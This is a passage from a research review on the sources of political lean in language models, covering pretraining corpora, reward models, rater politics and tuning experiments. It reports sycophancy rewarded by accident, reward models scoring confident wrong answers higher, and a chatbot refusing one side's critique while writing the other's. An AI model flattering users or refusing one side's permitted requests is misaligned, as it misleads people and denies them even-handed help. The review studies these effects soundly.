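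The base models' answers mostly leaned the same way as the tuned models' answers, but weakly and inconsistently. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo's answers firmly supported environmental protection, social welfare and a liberal society, and opposed liberal economic policy and restrictions on migration. The DPO stage changed little. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the direction of the lean probably comes from pretraining, but say they cannot tell whether later training strengthened the lean or only made the answers more consistent.

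The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. For a correlation of 0.88 across eight independent points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, and these eight issues are not independent, since people who want more social welfare also tend to want less free-market economics. Any two sources that lean left will agree on most of the list, so the views of a left-leaning columnist who had never seen OLMo's training data would probably correlate highly with it too.

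The pretraining sets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that comparing models can't show which set a model's views came from. A correlation depends only on the pattern across issues, so it would stay the same if tuning doubled the strength of every stance.

The same issue label can also cover different subjects. In the OLMo 2 analysis, the base models supported an open foreign policy and the pretraining documents didn't. But the statements on open foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about subjects such as the Middle East, Russia and Guantánamo.

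In a test with more data points, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents about those cases. The answers of two early OLMo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their pretraining corpus, but no significant correlation with the opinions of surveyed Americans. This supports the idea that pretraining matters, but several models from other developers also correlated with Dolma, so here too the result may reflect a slant that most web text shares.

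Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its later training data, which seems to conflict with what Ceron and colleagues report. However, Xu and colleagues had very little relevant data. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the supervised set, and only 10 had any in the preference set. Searching for specific court cases will also miss a general tendency to favor environmental protection, which is easier to find by classifying whole documents by policy.

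### Support for environmental protection

Ceron and colleagues tested whether OLMo 3's supervised and DPO sets contained stronger stances than the pretraining sets combined. On environmental protection, the supervised set was significantly more supportive, but the DPO set was not. So if later training data made OLMo 3 more supportive of environmental protection, the supervised example answers are a more likely cause than the DPO preference data. The measurement is fairly good on this issue. When the better of two classifiers labeled a document as taking a particular position on environmental protection, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with an average of 77% across all eight policies.

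A result that is not significant does not prove that the DPO set matches the pretraining data, though. The counts for OLMo 2 point the other way:

| OLMo 2 analysis | Documents supporting environmental protection | Documents opposing it | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pretraining sets combined | 6,077 | 1,464 | 81% |
| Supervised set | 304 | 9 | 97% |
| DPO set | 1,312 | 73 | 95% |

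In that generation, both later datasets were much more favorable to environmental policy than the pretraining data, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Whether preference data increases a model's support for environmental policy may therefore depend on the dataset, even within one developer's model family.

The measured imbalance also depends on the choice of classifier. In an earlier round of the OLMo 2 analysis, about 12% of the political documents in Dolma supported environmental protection and 1% opposed it, a ratio of about 12 to 1. In later counts for the corpus, the ratio of supporting to opposing documents was 4 to 1.

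Environmental protection is also a broader subject than fossil fuels. A document in favour of cleaner rivers or national parks could count as support even though its writer might want more gas drilling. The result makes it plausible that OLMo's answers would favour a faster phase-out of fossil fuels, but nobody counted documents on that question.

### Chosen and rejected answers

The figures for the DPO set have a more basic problem. The effect of DPO on a model's climate policy answers depends on how the chosen and rejected answers differ, and the total amount of green text in the dataset is a poor measure of that difference.

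If both answers in each of 100 pairs about fossil fuels support a phase-out, and the judge picks the clearer one, all the answers lean the same way. But the judge's choices don't train the model to prefer that position over its opposite. If each pair instead contains one answer for a phase-out and one against, and the judge always picks the one in favour, the dataset trains the model to support a phase-out, even though its answers are evenly split.

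Ceron and colleagues report one ratio and one set of stances for the whole DPO set, with no separate figures for chosen and rejected answers. Their ratio of 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one describes the text used in OLMo 3's preference tuning, but doesn't show whether the chosen answers were further left than the rejected ones. Since the data is public, it would be easy to classify both answers in every political pair and count how often the judge chose the one further to the left.

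The supervised set does not have this problem, because the model learns to imitate every example answer in it. The set's ratio of 6.28 is a more direct sign of what the training encouraged.

### Llama before and after tuning

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that tuning could make a model more balanced. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta publishes in a base version and a tuned "Instruct" version. Meta made the Instruct version through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, selection of the model's best answers and DPO.

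Tam gave both versions 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. The base model often wrote partisan continuations, on a side that varied with the prompt. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", that Medicare for All would be a disaster, and that Donald Trump's presidency was a disaster for the environment. Given the opening words "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote as if it were that conservative think tank. The Instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on both sides, and it described the Heritage Foundation as an outsider would. Tam judged the Instruct model's output balanced on every prompt, but does not report any ratings by independent readers.

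The study also examined Llama's activations, the 4,096 numbers that each of its 32 layers produces as it processes a text. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a writer's party from the activations at layer 18. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a partisan score, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. In a random pair of tweets, one from each party, the Republican tweet scores higher about 93.5% of the time.

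Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The Instruct model's scores ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The standard deviation, which depends less on extreme cases such as the Heritage Foundation prompt, fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

An important weakness of this comparison is that Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model and then applied the same weights to the base model, where partisanship might correspond to a different combination of activations. Tam therefore cautions against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. The scores do seem to fit the text, since the prompt about the Heritage Foundation scored highest and the one about the American Civil Liberties Union lowest. But only a second probe, trained on the base model, could show how far its own partisan signal had shrunk.

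Some of the narrowing may have little to do with politics. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, to see what the two versions were responding to. The 84 prompts activated 706 features in the base model but only 244 in the Instruct model. If a tuned model handles every prompt in much the same formal, orderly way, its range would be narrower on almost any scale, including a partisan one.

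Such a scale can mislead as a measure of political lean. The Instruct model's average score, 0.169, is on the Republican side, although its answers did not lean right. Tam traced about two-thirds of the score to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The largest of the individual features that raised the score responded to numbered points and formal citations, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

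Tam then changed the activations directly. Strengthening a feature linked to progressive advocacy made the base model argue against limits on abortion funding, while the Instruct model kept describing a debate. Tam concludes that tuning cut the connection between the partisan information in the model and the text it writes, but left the information in place. "Cut" may be too strong a word, because in earlier work on the Instruct model, pushing the activations along the whole partisan direction reversed some of its stances. At the strongest setting, the single policy features moved the score by only about 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 12 for the whole direction. Tuning may just have increased how far the activations must be pushed before the model takes a side.

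### Balance in open answers, a lean in forced ones

These studies all found political content in models before preference tuning, but the lean differed. Santurkar and colleagues found base models that were roughly balanced or slightly closer to conservatives, Ceron and colleagues found a weak lean to the left, and Tam found partisan text on both sides. These results are compatible if a base model has no settled position and continues each text as its likely author would. A think tank's name, the opening of an editorial and a survey question suggest different authors. The average over many prompts can still lean left because the training text does.

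The findings differ more sharply for tuned models. OpenAI's later models and OLMo took left-leaning positions, while Llama gave balanced answers. Tam attributes this difference to the tests. Both Santurkar and colleagues and Ceron and colleagues used *forced choice*, which makes the model pick an option and rules out a balanced or qualified answer, while the test of Llama allowed it to list arguments. A model could have learned to give both sides when it can and to lean left when it must choose.

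This explanation is plausible, and it fits with how preference tuning can reward answers that most raters find acceptable. But Tam did not give Llama the questionnaires, and the other two teams did not collect free-form answers from their models, so the difference could also come from the models themselves. Researchers dispute how much forced answers reveal about ordinary use. If a user asks whether a country should burn more gas, a chatbot might survey the arguments fairly, but the same chatbot might say no when told to answer yes or no.

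Ceron and colleagues measured OLMo's stances after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, and found little change. This suggests that most of OLMo's lean was present before preference tuning. Pretraining probably supplied its direction, and supervised fine-tuning made it firmer or at least more consistent. Preference tuning of earlier chatbots may still have contributed indirectly, because recent web text includes their output. ChatGPT's lean may have developed differently, since OpenAI collected its own preference data from its own raters, under guidelines that at one point specifically mentioned arguments for fossil fuels.

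## What reward models score higher

OpenAI keeps the ratings behind ChatGPT private, along with the reward models it trained on them. But other companies and research groups have released reward models, and researchers can easily test these by entering a left-leaning statement and a right-leaning one on the same topic and comparing the scores. Unlike a chatbot, a reward model cannot refuse or give an evasive answer.

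Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of this kind in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Santurkar and colleagues had found that tuned models leaned further left than base models, and Fulay's team wanted to know why. Preference data usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so any of the three could cause a lean that appears during tuning.

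### Matched statements from left and right

The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money."

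Two of the researchers read random samples and found no mislabeled statements. GPT-3.5 also classified the statements in 300 pairs, and its labels matched the intended ones for 295 of the left-leaning statements and 292 of the right-leaning ones, though it had also written the statements. Gemma, a small Google model, gave the correct label an average probability of 81% for left-leaning statements and 65% for right-leaning ones.

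Fulay and colleagues then scored every statement with three open reward models: one from OpenAssistant, one from RAFT, and UltraRM. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

### Reading the scores by topic

To compare topics, the team used a regression, which splits each score into separate contributions:

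reward = model + topic + R × (main effect + extra effect for the topic)

R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The "model" term accounts for some reward models giving higher scores to everything, and the "topic" term accounts for some topics getting higher scores. The expression in brackets is the gap in scores between right-leaning and left-leaning statements on a topic. A negative gap means left-leaning statements score higher.

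For the three standard reward models, the main effect is −0.516 and the extra effect for climate change is −0.855, so the gap on climate change is about −1.37. On taxation the extra effect is +0.641, so the gap is about +0.13, in favour of right-leaning statements. The table gives these sums for eight of the 15 topics. Its last two columns are for reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only on true and false statements.

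| Topic | Standard models: extra effect | Standard models: gap | Truth-trained models: extra effect | Truth-trained models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.855 | −1.371 | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −0.843 | −1.359 | +0.037 | −0.013 |
| Infrastructure | −0.566 | −1.082 | +0.013 | −0.037 |
| Renewable energy | −0.344 | −0.860 | −0.061 | −0.111 |
| Labour unions | −0.153 | −0.669 | −0.182 | −0.232 |
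| Death penalty | +0.033 | −0.483 | +0.201 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | +0.167 | −0.349 | −0.051 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.125 | +0.081 | +0.031 |

In a regression of this form, the main effect is normally the gap on one reference topic that has no row of its own, not an average over all topics. The effect for taxation is highly significant, but this means only that the gap on taxation differs from the gap on the reference topic. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives the taxation gap a margin of error of about 0.23 either way, so the gap could easily be zero. The gap on climate change is far larger than its margin of error, which is about 0.32.

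Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.37 corresponds to raters choosing the left-leaning statement about 80% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because the regression pools three models with different scales, and all three learned from full answers rather than single sentences.

The climate gap is not necessarily a fault, because in some of the climate pairs one statement may accept the fact of human-caused warming and the other deny it. This reasoning applies less to renewable energy, where the gap is still −0.86 even though the arguments are mostly about subsidies, costs and jobs.

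### Training on truth alone

The standard models couldn't show which goal of tuning produced the lean, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models with truth as the only goal. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, and used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods
- FEVER, which has claims based on Wikipedia
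- SciQ, which has school-level science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote for the study

In each case the new model learned to give the true statement a higher score than the false one. The team used three model sizes and four datasets, and trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different splits of the data.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements again got higher average scores, and the larger models usually leaned further left. Training a reward model to prefer true statements can therefore produce a political lean even when nobody expresses a political preference, which Fulay and colleagues had not expected.

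The two sets of models score on different scales, so the truth-trained models' gap of −0.066 on climate change can't be compared directly with the standard models' gap of −1.37. The pattern across topics is comparable, and it differs between the two sets. In the standard models, climate change has the widest gap of any topic. In the truth-trained models, its extra effect of −0.016 is smaller than its standard error, so climate does not stand out. Their scores do lean slightly further left on renewable energy than on the reference topic, by 0.061. Training on truth did not reproduce whatever made climate stand out in the standard models. That may have come from the preference data, although the standard models also had different base models.

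The truth-trained models show the widest gap between left- and right-leaning statements on labour unions, and they score right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty. Science textbooks settle neither topic. If these models leaned left because the facts do, as a common defence of left-leaning chatbots holds, the gap should be widest where the facts most clearly favour one side, and climate change is the obvious candidate. The models may have been too small to connect what they learned about true statements with climate science, since the largest had 6.9 billion parameters. The title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) suggests that a left lean is unavoidable, but the results on the death penalty and taxation fit poorly with any strong version of that view.

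### Rival explanations

One possible cause is political material in the truth datasets. Fulay and colleagues searched for it with a list of keywords, read what the search found and removed the political examples before training. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. The flagged items included 35 SciQ questions about climate change, one of which had a correct answer that attributed recent warming to human actions. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found very little, so openly political content is an unlikely cause. However, the team inspected several hundred of the machine-written facts and found that 5% to 10% were not clearly true or false, so a few opinions may have remained.

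Writing style could also explain the political lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contain "not" more often, a reward model could learn to score the word lower and penalise right-leaning statements by accident. To test this, the team trained a much simpler program that only counts words and two- or three-word phrases. On the machine-written facts, it leaned in much the same way as the reward models, so style probably explains the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models.

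That test rules out simple word patterns for most of the data, but not tone, confidence or sentence structure. Later work gives good reason to worry about these. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained on preference data often rely on superficial features more heavily than the data justifies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Fulay's team used. On school mathematics questions, the OpenAssistant model did no better than chance at scoring a correct answer above a wrong one, until the researchers made the correct answer longer. Several newer models instead gave long answers lower scores. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with an admission of doubt.

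The machine-written test statements are a further weakness that affects both the standard and truth-trained models. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two statements in a pair alike in style and length, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction. In their published examples, the lengths are similar but the tone often differs. The left-leaning statement tends to promise rights or benefits, while the right-leaning one says that something should be illegal, wastes money or undermines tradition. A reward model that merely favoured pleasant language would then appear to lean left. On taxes, the right often has the more cheerful message, that lower rates help the economy grow, which might explain why the gap reverses there. This is a guess, but somebody could test it by rating the tone of each statement in the public dataset. The team accepts that it cannot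 rule out a systematic difference in style.

Fulay and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned from pretraining which issues are politically charged. If scientific language and left-leaning opinions tend to appear together in Pythia's pretraining text, training it to reward scientific statements could also raise the scores of those opinions. The experiments cannot exclude this. All 12 combinations started from Pythia and were tested on the same statements, so the results are not independent, and 11 out of 12 is much weaker evidence than 11 heads in 12 coin tosses. A useful control would have been to train Pythia on the same pairs with the labels "true" and "false" assigned at random, because a left lean in those models could not have come from rewarding truth.

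### Values that follow the base model

Christian and colleagues offer the best evidence that a reward model can take its values from its base model. They note that Fulay's team did not determine the source of the political lean, and they looked for the source of a different kind of lean. Besides the training experiment with Llama and Gemma, they examined ten leading reward models that other developers had built on one of those two. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

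They then compared words for agency (achieving one's own goals), such as "success", with words for communion (forming and keeping relationships), such as "love". The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words before they were turned into reward models.

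The researchers also tracked the difference during training. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Training on about 100,000 comparisons mitigated this gap, but reward models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both of the others after that many. Two reward models from another team kept a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

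None of this measured political leaning, and agency and communion are poor substitutes for it because conservatives and liberals both value freedom and family. The same models' scores for moral vocabulary don't match a left-right split either. Moral psychologists generally find that liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for fairness and authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

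The results still make inheritance from the base model a plausible explanation for the bias in Fulay's truth-trained models. The 4,000 machine-written facts and falsehoods made only about 2,000 pairs, and reward models trained on far more pairs still showed clear traces of Llama and Gemma. Ceron and colleagues also found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the pretraining sets they studied, including Pythia's. A direct test would score Fulay's statements with reward models built from several base models and trained on identical data.

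*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead attributes such a tilt to the raters, describing any systematic tilt in a learned reward as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". This disagrees with Christian and colleagues less than it seems to, because the analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it perfectly, conditions under which the base model's influence would disappear. Christian and colleagues show that this influence can persist with the amounts of data people actually use.

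### Newer reward models

Fulay's political test is now two years old, and tests of newer reward models have mostly measured something else. The closest is *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to Pew survey questions. Two of the seven, UltraRM and the OpenAssistant model, were also in Fulay's test, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the models are not much newer than Fulay's.

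Elle turned each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measured how closely these matched each group's answers, much as Santurkar and colleagues had done with chatbots. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while those with more extreme political ideologies ranked low. One would not expect these results from a model with strongly progressive opinions.

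It does not refute Fulay's result either, because the two methods measure different things. If a model spreads its answers almost evenly, like the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, a faint lean barely affects the match. Such a model could still give the left-leaning statement a slightly higher score in pair after pair. Preference tuning responds to these differences between answers, so Fulay's comparison is probably the better guide to which way tuning would move a chatbot.

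Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, several of them much stronger than Fulay's, on social stereotypes and moral choices. Leading models gave higher scores to sentences that go against racial and religious stereotypes, but also to sentences that match stereotypes about gender and occupations. Averaging these tendencies could give a score near zero, which would look like neutrality. A political average could also hide opposing biases, for instance if a model leaned left on energy and right on taxes.

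They also found that the wording of a task can greatly change the result. On one set of everyday moral judgements, a 70-billion-parameter model picked the acceptable action 39% of the time under one prompt and 99.6% of the time under a clearer one. Scores for bare political statements may therefore be misleading, because in training a reward model judges answers to a user's question. A better test for the fossil-fuel case would have the model score two equally good essays written for the same request, one for more drilling and one against. Companies could also run this test on their private reward models, which may lean differently from any of the open ones.

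### Who the raters are and what their politics changes

If preference data causes the climate gap in the standard models, the politics of the people who supplied it could matter a great deal. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a typical dataset contains little beyond the prompt, the answers and a label for the preferred one.

The number of raters can also be small. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 115 annotators behind the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers. Each annotator judged nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, and only one person judged each prompt. The file name of the RAFT reward model in Fulay's test suggests that it was trained on this dataset. A few dozen annotators with similar opinions could have noticeably affected the model, although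 nobody outside Anthropic knows what the annotators' opinions were.

Related annotation work gives some idea of who might apply. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes a dataset in which 398 people labelled the stance of news sentences about global warming. Of these, 46% were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 29% independents. If the same group compared two answers about phasing out fossil fuels, with every Democrat choosing the one in favour, every Republican choosing the one against, and everyone else splitting evenly, the answer in favour would win 62% of the time. That is close to the 60/40 split that was enough to tip a model heavily one way under hard tuning. Real raters would divide less neatly, and a company could recruit a different mix.

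In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five qualities. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Political orientation had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness, which is the quality developers most often ask raters to judge.

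The team then used DPO to tune seven models on ratings of emotional awareness, once with liberals' ratings and once with conservatives'. The models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. For comparison, tuning on everybody's ratings raised the score by 0.083 over an untuned model, so the choice of raters made a real difference. This difference did not carry over to toxicity.

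This is the most direct evidence that raters' politics can affect a tuned model, but it is far from showing that the model leans politically. All the prompts were about gender, and the team did not test the tuned models' stances on any political question. Raters on the same political side also disagreed a good deal about toxicity. Agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

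Recruiting a politically balanced group of raters might not be enough to remove a political lean, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they wanted very different values in a chatbot's everyday advice. Some favoured answers that respected religion and tradition, for example, while others preferred secular ones. Yet 21 leading models, answering in English, almost always expressed secular values and emphasised personal freedom. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional only about 15% of the time.

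To test how this affects training, the team had an AI judge always choose the more traditional answer, then tuned a small Llama model on its choices with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With ordinary candidates, the tuned model's answers were more traditional than the original model's only 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the candidates came from a prompt asking for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 81%. The same could happen with energy policy. If all the candidate answers favour a faster phase-out of fossil fuels, hiring more raters who oppose it would change very little.

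## Training experiments that add or remove a political lean

Showing that training causes a political lean requires changing the training and checking whether the lean changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for traditional values by varying the answers a judge could choose from. Other researchers have done it for politics, first by training on partisan text and later by altering the reward.

### Fine-tuning on partisan text

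David Rozado, who in 2022 had blamed ChatGPT's lean on its training text, gave an early demonstration in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three political versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. He trained LeftWingGPT on text from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and books by writers including the environmentalist Bill McKibben. He trained RightWingGPT on text from magazines such as *National Review* and from writers including the economist Thomas Sowell. For DepolarizingGPT, he used the work of a think tank that tries to combine the two sides' perspectives. He also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate extra example answers for each version.

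The left and right versions each needed just over 30,000 short pieces of training text, about seven million tokens. On a set of political orientation tests, LeftWingGPT scored further left, RightWingGPT further right, and DepolarizingGPT closer to the centre. Rozado judged DepolarizingGPT's answers to be consistently moderate rather than a mix of left-wing and right-wing ones.

This was supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, and the left and right texts differed in subject and style as well as politics. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a more closely matched design, in which researchers tuned Llama and Mistral models on questions that each had one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A cleaner test of preference tuning would keep the questions and possible answers the same and change only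 which answers score highly.

### A reward with a political setting

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a reward from separate parts that people can read, because it is hard to tell how much of an ordinary reward model's score depends on politics.

The team started with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. About 60% of the items concern being helpful or avoiding harm. An early version had a single item for political balance. The team replaced it with two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, so that an answer with strong arguments for both sides would score differently from an answer with none for either.

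Many of the items hardly ever applied to the test questions, so the experiments used only 89 of them. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on these items:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₈₉ × s₈₉

Each s is the answer's score on one item, and each w is that item's weight. To find starting weights, the team gave a model the full constitution, had it rank several answers to the same question, and calculated which weights best predicted its rankings. They did this separately for three open models that already worked as assistants: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded and ranked its own set of answers.

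The team then added a political setting, here called k:

new reward = old reward + (k / 2) × d × (C − L)

C is the answer's score for conservative argument, and L is its score for liberal argument. The constant d is the standard deviation of the old rewards across the political answers, which puts k on a sensible scale. A positive k raises the reward for conservative argument and lowers the reward for liberal argument by the same amount.

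For example, suppose two answers about rent control have equal old rewards. In the first, the conservative argument scores one point higher than the liberal one, and in the second it scores one point lower. The first answer's new reward is then higher than the second's by d when k is 1, and by 3d when k is 3. The team used values of k from −3 to 3, plus two extreme settings in which political argument determined the choice and the old reward only broke ties.

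Gaebler and colleagues trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. For each of 1,000 political questions, they used the highest-scoring of nine candidate answers, which differed in how strongly they argued for each side. The training set also included answers to potentially harmful requests and 500 ordinary instruction-following examples.

The questions, candidates and training procedure stayed the same at every setting. Differences in lean between the models must therefore come from the reward, apart from some chance variation, since the team trained only one model per setting. The experiment is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between a model's answers and its training data.

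### How far the models moved

A language model wrote the 2,000 test and training questions, which cover 25 US political topics in left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. Another model read each answer without the question and estimated whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it more, on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

Raising k, a single number in the reward, moved all three models from liberal answers toward conservative ones. The tuned versions covered about as wide a political range as existing open and commercial models from different developers did on the same questions, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

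The lean from training on topics such as rent control and immigration also carried over to seven topics that the team had left out of training: climate and energy, abortion, free speech, gender, guns, race and religion. The evidence on climate is weaker, because the published result pools 200 questions from all seven topics. If the questions were spread evenly, only about 29 would concern climate and energy. Training also included the related topic of environment and land use, so climate was a less demanding test than guns or religion. Gaebler and colleagues released the questions, answers and scores, so anyone could easily calculate a separate figure for climate.

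The question writer was told to leave out mainly factual questions, so the climate questions should be about matters such as carbon taxes rather than the cause of warming. Even so, a model could become more conservative on climate either by making a sound case for cheap and reliable energy or by casting doubt on established science. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so its scores would not distinguish between the two. The reward also included items for accuracy, which should have discouraged false claims at the moderate settings, but at the extreme settings they could only break ties.

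Changing the political setting had little effect on how harmful the models' answers were. But when the team raised the reward for helpfulness, some models gave more liberal answers, especially the versions of Gemma with a strong conservative setting. Perhaps the extra reward weakened the effect of the conservative setting, but the result still shows that a developer can shift a model's politics while adjusting something else.

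General knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some tuned models scored lower than the models they started from. Each of these checks used 200 questions, which gives a score of 75% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the checks could have missed a modest loss.

### Rewards that nobody intended

A developer can also reward something by accident. When Gaebler and colleagues calculated the starting weights for Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive. Gemma had ranked the answers using a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but its rankings favoured answers that shifted toward the user's opinion. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

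An answer that agrees with the user may simply be right, so measuring sycophancy required a comparison. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new answer from the model, and checked whether the original answer had shifted toward the user's view. The team lowered the reward for any such shift. They also penalised shifts away from the user's view, so that a model could not score well by contradicting every user.

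To test the penalty, the team asked models to rate the same piece of work from 1 to 5, once for a user who claimed to like it and once for a user who claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training had used poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. Some difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes. The team did not test political opinions this way, so it is unclear whether the penalty would work on questions such as a carbon tax.

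Another of their experiments gives unusually direct evidence that prejudice in preference labels can reach a chatbot. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held almost entirely by women and the other almost entirely by men. The team altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical recommendation, trained ordinary reward models on 400 labelled pairs, and used them to choose answers for fine-tuning. The more labels the team altered, the more stereotypical the fine-tuned models' job recommendations became. The bias also carried over to film recommendations.

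With the 89-item reward, the same altered labels had little effect. Its items can penalise treating men and women differently, but none can directly reward favouring one sex. This limit would probably not prevent political bias, because the reward has separate items for left-leaning and right-leaning argument. Raters who preferred one side could make the weights of those two items diverge. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, the developer could see this and change the weights back.

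### Rewarding equal treatment

A developer can try to make a model treat both sides alike rather than move it left or right. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, tried this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They were concerned with bias that shows only when someone compares answers. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a shorter, more qualified critique instead.

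They define two kinds of asymmetry. The first is in rhetoric, such as hedging claims that favour one side but stating the other side's flatly. The second is in help, such as writing a full argument for one side but refusing or lecturing when asked for the opposing one. Fixing either problem can leave the other in place. A model that is evasive about everything treats both sides alike but helps neither. One that writes whatever propaganda the user requests is helpful, but it may still use different rhetoric for each side.

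The team trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the prompts addressed helpfulness. For each issue, a language model wrote four mirrored requests: how good the left's position is, how bad it is, and the same two for the right. A judge model scored each answer separately from 0 to 5, with low scores for refusing, hedging or arguing the opposite case. The team aimed for equal treatment by pushing all four kinds of answer toward the same high score, without comparing the mirrored answers directly.

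The other half of the prompts simply asked the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one subtly left-leaning answer and one subtly right-leaning answer. The judge placed Qwen's answer on a scale between these two, and also scored whether it had substance and reached a real conclusion. The reward was the product of the two marks:

| Qwen's answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
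|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but only lists facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the marks prevents the model from earning a reward through blandness alone. It also gives a somewhat slanted verdict a higher reward than a balanced answer ending in "the debate continues". This scoring reflects a choice about what a good political answer looks like, and developers who want chatbots not to give opinions would choose differently.

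### Results and costs of consistency training

Phan and colleagues tested the model on 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked it to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, in five different wordings, which gave 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 judged the answers. The table also shows some of the existing models that the team tested:

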